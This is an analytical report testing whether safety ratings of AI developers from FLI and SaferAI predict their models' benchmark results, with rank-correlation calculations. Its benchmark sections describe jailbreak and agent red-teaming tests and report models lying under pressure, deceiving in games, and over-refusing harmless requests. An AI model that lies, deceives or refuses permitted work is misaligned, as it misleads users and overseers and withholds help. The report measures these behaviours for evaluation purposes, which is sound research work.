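# Whether AI developers' safety ratings predict how safely their models behave

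## What the ratings grade and what the benchmarks measure

AI safety ratings are grades that outside organisations give AI developers for how carefully they manage the risks of their products. These developers mostly build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Assessors base the grades on each company's policies, published test reports and public promises. Safety benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that test the models themselves. Researchers use them to see, for example, whether a model will explain how to make a bomb or lie when pressured.

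A company's safety rating is mostly evidence about its documents and organisation. A school choosing a chatbot might see a C+ for one company and an F for another, and suppose that the C+ company makes the safer system. That may well be true, but whether ratings predict how models behave is an empirical question. The answer depends a good deal on how people produce the ratings and the benchmark scores.

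### How the ratings are made

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is among the ratings with the widest scope. FLI, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, graded six companies in the first edition in November 2024. The fourth edition, from Summer 2026, covers nine: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai.

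The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators, which are fairly concrete facts about each company. One is whether the company pays outsiders who find ways round its models' safeguards. According to the evidence sheet for that indicator, Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats the safeguards across many questions), xAI's programme excludes model behaviour, and four companies have no known public programme.

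The indicators fall into six domains. Risk Assessment (six indicators) covers the dangerous-capability tests a company runs and the outsiders it allows to check them. Safety Frameworks (four) covers its published policy for severe risks. Existential Safety (four) covers plans and research for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Governance & Accountability (four) covers legal structure and whistleblower protection, and Information Sharing (ten) covers what the company discloses and how it lobbies. Current Harms (nine) includes four sets of benchmark results. Its other five indicators cover watermarks, privacy, military use, past incidents, and protection against fine-tuning, which is further training that can remove a model's safeguards.

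Most of the evidence is public, with a cut-off of June 3, 2026. FLI also sent every company a 35-question survey, and five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts in machine learning and governance then read this evidence and gave each company a letter grade per domain, grading only the domains close to their own fields. They graded against absolute standards. An A in Risk Assessment requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations with independent review, and an F means no credible assessment. The weights within a domain were not fixed, so one reviewer could give a C based mainly on whistleblowing policy and another could give a C based mainly on company structure.

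FLI converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains, so each domain counts for a sixth of the overall grade whether it has four indicators or ten. The best overall grade in the Summer 2026 edition was Anthropic's 2.66, a C+. The individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the seven reviewers disagreed.

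Comparing these grades with benchmark results is partly circular, because the reviewers saw benchmark results before they graded Current Harms. The overall grade therefore partly reflects model behaviour, and without fixed weights there is no way to calculate how much. The simplest remedy is to drop that domain and average the other five, which gives a figure called here the practice score.

Even the practice score includes factors with no obvious effect on a model's behaviour. The Information Sharing indicators include whether a company answered FLI's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a halt to the development of superintelligence. An endorsement doesn't change how a model is trained. Outside testing before release, however, can change a model's behaviour, because testers can find a fault that the company then fixes.

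SaferAI, a research nonprofit that specialises in risk management, uses much narrower material. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored only safety frameworks, the policies in which companies set out how they will identify and limit severe risks from their models. Twelve companies had published one after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. The researchers scored each on 65 criteria from a scheme that adapts practices from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, even if only in words.

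SaferAI scores each criterion in set steps from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). A company that says it "may" take a measure scores lower than one that says it "will". The researchers weight the criteria by how important they consider them, and group them into four dimensions that count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Two researchers did the first scoring and two more checked it for consistency. Unlike FLI, SaferAI publishes the reasoning behind every one of its 780 scores, so readers can dispute any of them. The totals ranged from 8% to 34%.

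SaferAI scores companies' written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge can differ from their conduct. Scores will be too low for a company that is careful but documents little, and too high for one that promises much but does little. As an example of the latter, they cite xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a published summary of a model's tests and limits) although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. The criteria also don't assess the quality of the commitments, so a company can gain marks for setting a danger threshold even if it is so high that no model would reach it in time.

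They accepted this because an earlier SaferAI rating, in 2024, also counted model cards and research papers, which favoured large companies that publish a lot. FLI has a milder version of the same problem, since it relies mainly on public material and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The two ratings are not quite independent, because FLI's Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, though FLI's reviewers set the grades.

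### What the benchmarks measure

FLI cites four sets of benchmarks, and a high number does not mean the same thing on all of them.

Stanford researchers assembled HELM Safety from five existing tests, which *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes with examples. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 short, plainly dangerous requests. HarmBench has a few hundred more, on topics such as fraud, misinformation and chemical weapons. The prompts in the third test come from old conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. HELM now replays them as a fixed list, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* describes.

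Of the other two tests, BBQ measures prejudice. In one question, a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene of a bombing, and the model has to say which of them probably planted the bomb. The only sound answer is that it doesn't know. XSTest partly measures over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. One of its 450 prompts is a question about how to "kill" a Docker process, a routine way to stop a program.

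Two AI models judge the answers, except on BBQ, where a check against the answer key is enough. The HELM Safety score is the mean of the five results and ranges from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less risk. So a model with a high score refuses blunt harmful requests, avoids stereotypes and still answers innocent questions that sound alarming.

FLI describes HarmBench as a measure of jailbreak resistance, and the original test applies 16 attack methods to its requests. HELM's version sends the requests without these attacks, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, so its scores don't show how a model would fare against a determined attacker. Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models on requests with machine-generated attack text added. Scores fell by about 26 percent on average, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 0.91 to 0.63. The researchers warn that no HELM Safety result can certify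 a model as safe.

*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) draws 314 categories of risk from 8 government regulations and 16 corporate policies. It covers them with 5,694 prompts, which AI models drafted and people revised. A model's score is the share of prompts it refuses. Helping with the risky task earns nothing, even if the help comes with an ethical warning. In 2024, scores ranged from 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 15% for Databricks's DBRX Instruct, so the test does distinguish between models.

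A model that refused everything would also score 100% on AIR-Bench, though Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that complete refusal may not be ideal. A high score is a sign of caution, but a model can get one either by judging requests well or by refusing too many.

*TrustLLM* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) covers more ground than either. It combines more than 30 datasets into six dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A total score is hard to interpret because avoiding factual errors counts alongside resisting jailbreaks. A company could presumably raise its score by building a more knowledgeable model, without changing what the model refuses to do. The scores in FLI's table all lie between 0.50 and 0.62, so small differences decide the order.

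The last set comes from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that runs a public dashboard of test results. Its Risk Index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100. This scale runs opposite to the earlier ones, with lower scores being safer according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

| Test | What the model faces | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (refusal set) | Expert questions about viruses, useful for research and also for weapons | It gives useful answers where experts think it should refuse |
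| Agent Red Teaming | Attacks on a model that is carrying out tasks, including instructions hidden in what it reads | The attacks often work |
| Humanity's Last Exam (miscalibration) | 2,500 very hard academic questions | Its stated confidence is far from its real accuracy |
| MASK | Pressure to state something at odds with its own expressed beliefs | It often lies |
| Machiavelli | 30 text-based games with goals to pursue | It often deceives |
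| TextQuests Harm | Text adventure games | It often does needless harm |

FLI and the Center for AI Safety describe the virology test's score differently. FLI calls it a rate of refusal, which would make a higher score safer. The Center for AI Safety describes it as the model's usefulness in answering, and only that description fits an average in which lower is safer. FLI defends its use of the six benchmarks by arguing that performance on them does not improve automatically as models grow larger, so a company cannot present a more capable model as a safer one.

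The ratings and these tests overlap less than the shared word "safety" suggests. Safety frameworks address catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Most HELM Safety questions are about ordinary harms such as harassment, fraud and bias, which a framework may not cover at all. The virology and agent tests come closest to what the frameworks cover. If SaferAI's scores were unrelated to results on BBQ, that would not be surprising or much of a criticism of either.

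### One grade, many models

Safety ratings grade a whole company, but a benchmark score applies to one version of one model, and every company on FLI's list has released several. Comparing the two therefore requires choosing a flagship model to represent each company.

FLI's choice of model for a company can vary even within one edition of the index. For xAI in Summer 2026, FLI took its evidence on risk assessment from documents about Grok 4.1, its evidence on privacy from Grok 4.2 and its benchmark results from Grok 4.3. In the previous edition, FLI's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists GLM-4.6 as Z.ai's model but has no result for it, while the companion sheet, *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), has results for GLM-4.5-Air. Meta's Summer 2026 flagship, Muse Spark, had no score on any of the four sets, which leaves eight companies to compare.

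Companies also replace their models quickly. On AIR-Bench, the score of xAI's flagship model rose from 0.40 in November 2025 to 0.77 in May 2026. Z.ai's rose from 0.55, sixth of eight companies, to 0.94, the highest. A comparison that holds at one point can therefore fail a few months later, even if no company changes its practices. The ratings also go out of date, but more slowly. SaferAI's score for Anthropic refers to a policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

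The tested model also differs somewhat from the product people use. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, HELM's testers run XSTest without a system prompt. A system prompt is the standing instructions a company places before a user's message. Most customers use a model that has one, often with separate filters as well.

### Agreement, confounding and cause

The usual way to measure whether two orderings match is a rank correlation. The common version, Spearman's rho, ignores the scores themselves and uses only each item's place in the order. Take four imaginary companies, A, B, C and D, which a rater places 1, 2, 3 and 4. Suppose a benchmark places them 2, 1, 3 and 4, so that A and B have swapped. For each company, take the difference between its two places and square it: 1, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 2. With *n* companies and a sum of squares *S*, the formula is

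rho = 1 − 6*S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

which here gives 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Identical orders give +1, a complete reversal gives −1, and unrelated orders come out near 0. On the CAIS tests, where low scores are good, the ranking has to start from the lowest score or the sign will come out backwards.

When only a few companies are compared, moving one of them can change rho sharply. If a rater ranks four companies A, B, C, D and the benchmark places A last but keeps the other three in the same order, rho falls from 1 to −0.2. A high rho can also arise by chance. Of the 24 possible orders of four companies, four give a rho of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce a rho that high one time in six. With eight companies, rho has to reach about 0.74 to meet the conventional standard for statistical significance, under which chance alone would produce a link that strong in either direction less than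 one time in twenty.

Even if rho were high, the orders could match because of a confounder, a third factor that affects both the ratings and the benchmark scores. Money could be one. A rich company can hire people to write a safety framework and answer FLI's survey, which raises its rating, and it can also spend more on post-training, the later stage of training that shapes what a model refuses. Its grade and its benchmark scores would then rise together even if the framework had never influenced a decision. Capability, meaning how well a model performs on tests of knowledge and reasoning, could also be a confounder.

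Statisticians can adjust for a confounder they are able to measure. A partial correlation is what remains of the link between two measures after they have taken a third into account. With invented numbers, suppose ratings correlate 0.6 with safe behaviour and 0.8 with capability, and capability correlates 0.7 with safe behaviour. The partial correlation is then

(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.7²)) ≈ 0.09.

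A respectable link has all but vanished.

People use "ratings predict behaviour" to make at least three different claims, and evidence for one is not always evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that companies with better safety grades tend to have models with better benchmark scores. A school choosing a chatbot only needs to know whether this is true, not why. A rank correlation is the right way to test it, given enough companies.

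The claim that the rating adds information beyond capability is a bigger one. Capability scores are easy to look up, and testers update them with every release. If the link disappears after adjusting for capability, the school could have ignored the ratings and bought the most capable model. A partial correlation tests this directly, but with eight companies and a third variable to adjust for, it rests on very little data.

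Regulators need a stronger finding, that the rated practices cause models to behave better. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and such a law makes more sense if frameworks change what models do. No single table of grades and scores can show this, because a company can improve its rating by signing a pledge without changing its models. Comparing one company's models before and after a real change in its practices is more informative.

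Precautions might also make every company's models safer even if safety grades and benchmark scores are unrelated. This could happen if the companies with the riskiest models take the most precautions. Similarly, the people who take the most medicine are seldom the healthiest, even when the medicine works.

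## FLI grades compared with benchmark scores for eight companies

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) Summer 2026 index contains both grades for companies' practices and benchmark scores for their models, so a first comparison needs no other source. Companies with higher grades tend to have models that hold up better under attack, but the link is much weaker for honesty and for refusals on AIR-Bench. With only eight companies, leaving one out can change a result a lot. The correlations below were calculated for this report from FLI's published figures.

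### Taking the benchmark scores out of the grade

FLI's overall grade already reflects the benchmark scores through the Current Harms domain, where FLI calls benchmark performance the clearest dividing line. Alibaba Cloud, for example, got a C- in that domain, and the comments there include praise for better benchmark results than expected. A match between the overall grade and the same benchmark results is therefore weak evidence that the grade predicts them.

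The practice score avoids most of this problem. Anthropic's grades in the other five domains are C+, B-, D+, B and B+, or 2.3, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3 on FLI's scale, so its practice score is their average, 2.52. Meta, whose flagship model has no benchmark scores, would come fourth of nine with a practice score of 1.12.

| Company | Flagship model | Practice score | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS average (lower is safer) |
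|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.52 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 2.12 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.94 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen3.6-Max | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.1 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
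| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

FLI collected the benchmark scores between May 14 and May 31, 2026. The practice scores fall into two groups, with three companies near 2 or above and five at 0.54 or below. A rank correlation uses only the order of the companies, so the 1.4-point difference between Google DeepMind and xAI counts the same as the 0.06-point difference between xAI and Alibaba.

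### The four correlations

In the HELM Safety calculation, for example, the companies are first ranked on each measure, and tied companies get the average of the places they share. DeepSeek and Mistral tie for seventh and eighth on practices, so each gets 7.5. The difference between each company's two ranks is then squared.

| Company | Practice rank | HELM Safety rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
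| Anthropic | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| xAI | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 5 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Z.ai | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 7.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mistral | 7.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The squares add up to 23, so

rho = 1 − (6 × 23) / (8 × 63) = 1 − 138/504 ≈ 0.73.

The simple formula is exact only when there are no ties. The exact version gives 0.72 here, and it differs from the simple formula by at most 0.03 for the other benchmarks and single tests in this comparison.

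The same steps give 0.83 for the CAIS average (with the lowest score ranked first), 0.61 for TrustLLM and 0.30 for AIR-Bench. All four correlations are positive, but only the one for the CAIS average is above 0.74, the threshold for statistical significance with eight companies. The one for HELM Safety is just below it.

HELM Safety averages five benchmarks, whose correlations with the practice scores differ considerably. The correlation is 0.75 for HarmBench, which tests plain harmful requests, 0.61 for SimpleSafetyTests, 0.20 for XSTest, and −0.11 for the replayed Anthropic conversations. Every company scores at least 0.89 on those conversations, so differences of a few hundredths decide the order. HarmBench separates the companies much better, with scores from 0.47 for Mistral to 0.99 for OpenAI and Alibaba. The fifth benchmark, BBQ, has other problems, described below.

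Z.ai accounts for much of the weak correlation between AIR-Bench refusal rates and practice scores. Its model has the highest refusal rate of the eight, but the company has only the sixth-best practice score. Excluding Z.ai raises the correlation from 0.30 to 0.56. The same model scored 0.46 on XSTest, far below the others, so its high refusal rate may partly reflect over-refusal.

The 0.61 correlation for TrustLLM is less reliable than it looks, because six of the eight totals lie between 0.57 and 0.60. Recalculating each total as the average of its six dimension scores, to one more decimal place, breaks the ties and lowers the correlation to 0.55.

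Using FLI's overall grade instead of the practice score would have raised some of these results and lowered others. The AIR-Bench result would have doubled to 0.60 and the TrustLLM result would have risen to 0.74, but HELM Safety would have fallen to 0.66 and the CAIS average to 0.79. Much of the decline comes from xAI, which ranks fourth of the eight on practices but sixth on the overall grade. Reviewers failed it on Current Harms, where they criticised the sexualised images that its chatbot Grok made of people, including children. These benchmarks test text, so they would not detect such images.

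Reviewers saw the benchmark scores when they assigned the Current Harms grade, yet its correlations with the four benchmarks are only 0.55 to 0.73. They evidently gave a lot of weight to other evidence, such as lawsuits over users' deaths. Circularity is a flaw in the overall grade, but in this edition it inflates the agreement with the benchmarks less than one might expect.

Dropping one domain does not completely remove the influence of benchmark scores on the grades. FLI showed every reviewer all the evidence, including the benchmark tables, so a reviewer who had just seen Mistral's scores might have graded its governance more harshly. FLI's summary of the Risk Assessment grades mentions the "concerning propensities" of an xAI model, although that domain is about testing, not behaviour. The effect is probably small where the evidence is a plain fact, such as whether a company has published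 a safety framework.

### Resistance to attack and honesty

The CAIS average correlates most strongly of the four with the practice scores, but it combines six quite different tests. A lower score is safer on all six, and the last row gives each test's correlation.

| Company | Agent Red Teaming | Virology | Miscalibration | MASK | Machiavelli | TextQuests Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44.5 | 42.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 56.0 | 20.8 |
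| OpenAI | 41.5 | 84.0 | 41.9 | 9.9 | 52.0 | 24.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 68.0 | 99.5 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 55.7 | 18.8 |
| xAI | 90.1 | 43.9 | 42.5 | 48.3 | 53.7 | 3.9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | no score | 99.5 | 66.3 | 38.5 | 60.1 | 17.2 |
| Z.ai | 75.8 | 98.4 | 58.5 | 15.8 | 56.6 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek | 90.9 | 100.0 | 57.1 | 32.6 | 54.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral | 90.9 | 100.0 | 80.5 | 58.6 | 66.1 | 19.5 |
| **rho** | **0.92** | **0.82** | **0.85** | **0.36** | **0.45** | **0.15** |

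Results on Agent Red Teaming, in which attackers try to make a model break its instructions while it works on a task, track the practice scores almost perfectly among the seven companies that have a result. Results on MASK, which pressures models to lie, hardly track them. Z.ai got Fs in three of its five practice grades, but its model lied slightly less often than Anthropic's. Google DeepMind has the third-best practice score but the second-worst MASK result.

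A likely reason is that several of the practices FLI grades are ways of finding attacks, and a company that fixes the weaknesses it finds should do better when a benchmark attacks its model. Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI offered $25,000 in spring 2026 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its biology questions. Google pays up to $20,000, with the highest rewards for "rogue actions" in its flagship products, which seem close to what Agent Red Teaming tests. OpenAI also gave the British government's AI Security Institute access to prototypes of its safeguards.

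The companies with lower grades commission little outside testing before release. FLI's evidence includes Z.ai's statement that it commissioned none, and FLI found no public mention of any commissioned by Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral.

The virology result fits the same explanation. Only the models from Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI score well below 100, meaning that they withhold a good share of the dangerous answers. All three companies have published safety frameworks, which usually cover biological weapons. Google DeepMind has one too, but its model scores 99.5, so a framework does not guarantee a low score. The models from the four companies without a framework all score 98.4 or more. If frameworks made no difference, the three lowest scores would all come from the four companies with frameworks about one time in fourteen.

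xAI is an odd case here. Its virology score is almost as good as Anthropic's, and attacks on its model work about as often as attacks on DeepSeek's. Its bug bounty excludes model behaviour, which may have something to do with the second result. FLI's reviewers also judged the thresholds in its framework effectively non-binding, so it's hard to credit the framework with the first.

None of the 28 indicators behind the practice score is about whether a model tells the truth. Some outside testing is related to honesty. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming and strategic deception, examined models from both OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release. OpenAI's model then had the best MASK score of the eight and Google's had nearly the worst, so the testing alone doesn't determine how a model scores. Honesty under pressure may come from post-training work that leaves few documents for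 a reviewer to grade.

TrustLLM's results weakly support the same conclusion. Its truthfulness scores have a correlation of just 0.16 with the practice scores, and Mistral, which ties for the lowest practice score, ranks second on truthfulness. The support is weak because the truthfulness dimension tests factual accuracy more than willingness to lie.

This causal explanation is a guess, and the miscalibration results are evidence against it. Miscalibration correlates with the practice scores almost as strongly as attack resistance does, although no practice on FLI's list is obviously connected to how accurately a model states its confidence. A general factor such as capability could produce both correlations even if bug bounties had no effect.

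Two of the weak correlations may also be due to a narrow range of scores. On Machiavelli, seven of the eight companies score between 52 and 60, and DeepSeek in third place and Anthropic in fifth are 1.4 points apart. TextQuests Harm scores are also close together, apart from xAI's 3.9. Small variations between runs might well reorder the companies on either benchmark. MASK scores run from 9.9 to 58.6, so the lack of a link there is harder to attribute to a narrow range.

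The difference between the correlations for attack resistance (0.92) and honesty (0.36) could be partly chance. With seven companies, the 95% interval for attack resistance runs from roughly 0.54 to 0.99. With eight companies, the interval for honesty, measured by MASK, runs from about −0.46 to 0.85. Because these intervals overlap, the data suggest but don't establish that honesty is less closely linked to companies' practices than attack resistance is.

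A company can also rank high on attack resistance without its models being well protected. OpenAI leads on Agent Red Teaming with a score of 41.5, still far from the ideal of zero.

### Alibaba and Google DeepMind

Two companies account for most of the disagreement between practice scores and benchmarks. On HELM Safety, most of it comes from Alibaba, which contributes 16 of the 23 points in the sum of squares. Alibaba's model has the best HELM Safety score, but the company's overall FLI grade is a D-, it has no safety framework, and reviewers gave it an F for Risk Assessment. Without Alibaba, the correlation for HELM Safety is 0.95.

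Over-refusal doesn't explain Alibaba's good result on ordinary chatbot safety, because the model also has the best XSTest score, 0.97. It does less well on the harder tests, with a score of 99.5 on virology and the second-worst results on both miscalibration and Machiavelli.

Alibaba could get both a D- from FLI and a 0.98 on HELM Safety because its low grades are mostly for things it hasn't published or done about severe risks, while most HELM Safety questions are about everyday risks. Ruling out Alibaba because of its grade would have been a mistake for a school worried about abusive answers, but not for a government worried about pathogens.

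FLI's grades and benchmark scores for Alibaba also refer to different models. The evidence for Risk Assessment is about Qwen 3.5 Max, while the benchmark tables list a preview of Qwen3.6-Max. This probably didn't affect the grade, because so little has been published about either model.

Google DeepMind is also an exception, ranking third on practices but sixth on the CAIS average, behind xAI, Z.ai and Alibaba. Its C+ for Risk Assessment matches Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and it gave outside testers two to three weeks with the model before release. Yet the model answered nearly all the dangerous virology questions and often lied under pressure. Without Google, the correlation for the CAIS average is 0.96.

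Google told FLI that it gives outside testers versions of its models without the protections that operate while a model is answering, which implies that its products have such protections. If the CAIS tests also ran without them, the scores understate how safe the products are. To excuse the scores, though, the protections would have to make a large difference, and a filter that stops a model from lying is harder to imagine than one that blocks dangerous virology questions.

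Alibaba might not rank above Google on the CAIS average if it had an Agent Red Teaming result. Without one, its 56.3 is the mean of five tests, while the other companies' averages use six. Any result above 64.5 would have put it behind Google, and the five companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI that took the test all scored 68 or more. The missing result also affects the correlation. Removing Agent Red Teaming for every company, so that all eight are compared on the same five tests, lowers the correlation from 0.83 to 0.66, while removing Alibaba instead raises it to 0.88.

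### Two suspect figures for Google

Two numbers in Google DeepMind's column can't be right. The first is Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 0.00 on BBQ, the HELM test of prejudice.

HELM runs BBQ as forced multiple choice, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *BBQ*. Each question has three possible answers, so even a model that understood nothing about prejudice would get about a third right by guessing. The previous flagship, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.96 in the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 table. The most likely explanation for the zero score is a fault in the run. The scoring accepts only exact matches, so the model may have written its answers in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise.

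HELM's average for Gemini seems to exclude the model's score of zero. The other four scores are 0.87, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.75, and their mean is 0.87, the printed figure. Including the zero would lower the mean to 0.70.

That correction would be sensible if it were applied to other companies too, but Mistral's average includes its BBQ score of 0.14, which is also worse than guessing. DeepSeek scored 0.49 and xAI 0.63, down from 0.97 and 0.94 for their earlier flagships. All six models with a BBQ score in November had 0.93 or more. A common fault in the test seems more likely than Google, xAI and DeepSeek all losing this ability within half a year.

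Counting Gemini's zero puts Google seventh on HELM Safety and cuts the correlation from 0.73 to 0.53. Dropping BBQ for all eight companies also gives 0.53, because Google falls to sixth and Z.ai to last. The published 0.73 therefore depends on BBQ, which probably failed as a test for some companies but lowered the scores of only some of them. The 0.53 without BBQ is the most defensible of the three figures.

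The second problem is that Gemini's AIR-Bench average, 0.77, is lower than all four of its risk-category scores (0.81, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.85), which is impossible however the categories are weighted. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro don't have this problem, with an average of 0.74 and category scores from 0.64 to 0.83. Either the average or the category scores in the newer table must come from a different run or a copying error. If the category scores are right, Google moves up to fifth on AIR-Bench and the correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.42, which is still weak.

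### How much depends on a few companies

These results depend heavily on individual companies. With one company removed at a time, the correlation for HELM Safety, as published, ranges from 0.59 without Z.ai to 0.95 without Alibaba, and it is 0.60 without Mistral.

The correlation between FLI grades and the CAIS average holds up better when one company is removed, staying between 0.74 and 0.96. However, a correlation across seven companies must reach about 0.79 to be significant, and the CAIS correlation falls below that when any one of Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek or Mistral is removed. The correlation with Agent Red Teaming is the most robust and never drops below 0.87.

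The CAIS result depends mostly on the companies at the two ends of the list. Anthropic and OpenAI are first and second on both measures, and DeepSeek and Mistral are at the bottom of both. Among the four in between (Google, xAI, Alibaba and Z.ai), the correlation is −0.4, so a better practice score goes with a slightly worse CAIS average. A correlation across only four companies means little, but it does show that the practice score is not a sound basis for choosing between, say, xAI and Google.

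The gap between the three leaders and the rest explains part of the link, but less than one might expect from the grades. Whether a company is in the top three has a correlation of about 0.5 with its CAIS average. Google's poor result weakens this correlation.

The middle of the practice ranking is uncertain because FLI publishes domain grades only as letters. FLI also publishes the overall grades as numbers, which show that it rounds down. Anthropic received a C+ (2.3) for a score of 2.66, which is much closer to a B- (2.7). OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in FLI's table but as a C+ in its text. If FLI also rounds domain grades down, an F can mean any score from 0 to just under 0.7, and 15 of the 40 letter grades used to calculate the eight practice scores are Fs.

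The overall scores are decimals, so they can be used to narrow down the domain scores behind the letter grades. xAI's overall score is 0.65, so its six domain scores add up to 3.90. Its F in Current Harms is worth between 0 and 0.7, which leaves 3.2 to 3.9 for the other five. Their average, the practice score, is therefore between 0.64 and 0.78. The same calculation gives 0.64 to 0.70 for Alibaba and 0.66 to 0.72 for Z.ai. These ranges overlap, so the three companies could be in any order.

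The correlation with HELM Safety ranges from 0.57 to 0.81 across the six possible orders. The correlation with the CAIS average stays between 0.76 and 0.85, so it is statistically significant in every order.

The number of comparisons is a further reason for caution. The results above include 15 correlations between practice scores and the published benchmarks or their parts. If none of the links were real, chance alone would produce about 0.75 significant results on average. Five of the correlations look significant, but they overlap, since three of them are parts of a fourth. A strict correction for 15 tests would require a correlation above 0.9 with eight companies and a higher one with seven, and none of the five would pass.

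On this evidence, companies with better practice scores probably have models that are harder to attack, and they may also have models that refuse dangerous biology questions. The strength of these links is very uncertain. For the CAIS average, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.83 runs from about 0.3 to 0.97, or from weak to nearly perfect.

### Newer models

The scores date from May 2026, and several of the models have successors. The Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the Summer 2026 edition of the index in early December, so there are no newer FLI grades for repeating the calculation.

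Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking models, publishes newer safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has reports on two flagship models from November 2026. In one test, a single jailbreak attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI is also ahead of Google on practices and on Agent Red Teaming, so this order is the expected one, but with only two companies it would occur by chance half the time.

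*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences in how safely leading models behave as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, did worst. The three companies with the lowest practice scores in the table, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, all release their leading models with open weights.

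## SaferAI's scores and how far the ratings agree

SaferAI's scores are a possible check on the FLI results, since a different organisation produced them from much narrower material. Anthropic and OpenAI score well above Google DeepMind and xAI, both in SaferAI's ratings and on most tests of the companies' models. But only four of the twelve companies SaferAI scored have results on the benchmarks FLI collected, which is too few to establish a link between its scores and how safely models behave. SaferAI's and FLI's ratings agree fairly well, though they draw on much of the same evidence.

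### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's framework the highest score, 34%, and Cohere's the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
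| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

These are no longer SaferAI's latest scores, since it updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

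The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately set an aspirational standard. To see what companies could achieve now, they combined the best score any company got on each criterion into one hypothetical framework. It would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the hypothetical framework would get 75% and the median company gets 20%. For example, seven of the twelve companies score zero on involving internal auditors.

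Stelling and colleagues suggest that closing this gap could make AI substantially safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". That is a big assumption, and their study doesn't test it. They scored companies' written commitments, so a company could reach 54% by copying all of its competitors' best commitments without changing the models it releases.

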